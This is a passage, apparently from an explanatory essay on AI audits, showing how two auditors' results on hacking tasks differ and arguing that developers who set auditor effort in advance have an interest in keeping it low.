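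A second auditor then tests the committed model on another 500 tasks from the same list, and the model completes 90, or 18%. Chance could explain the difference between the two scores. Combined, they give 16.5%, with a margin of error of about 2 points, so the claim looks stronger even though the second score was worse for the developer.

The second auditor also goes beyond the plan by giving the model better hacking tools and ten attempts at each task instead of one, which raises the score to 31%. Neither auditor made a mistake. The developer can truthfully say that its model passed the registered test, and a critic would also be right that a determined attacker would get past the threshold. In an election, the law defines what counts as a vote before counting starts. In an AI audit, somebody has to decide in advance how hard the auditor should try, and a developer that makes this decision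 has an interest in keeping that effort low.
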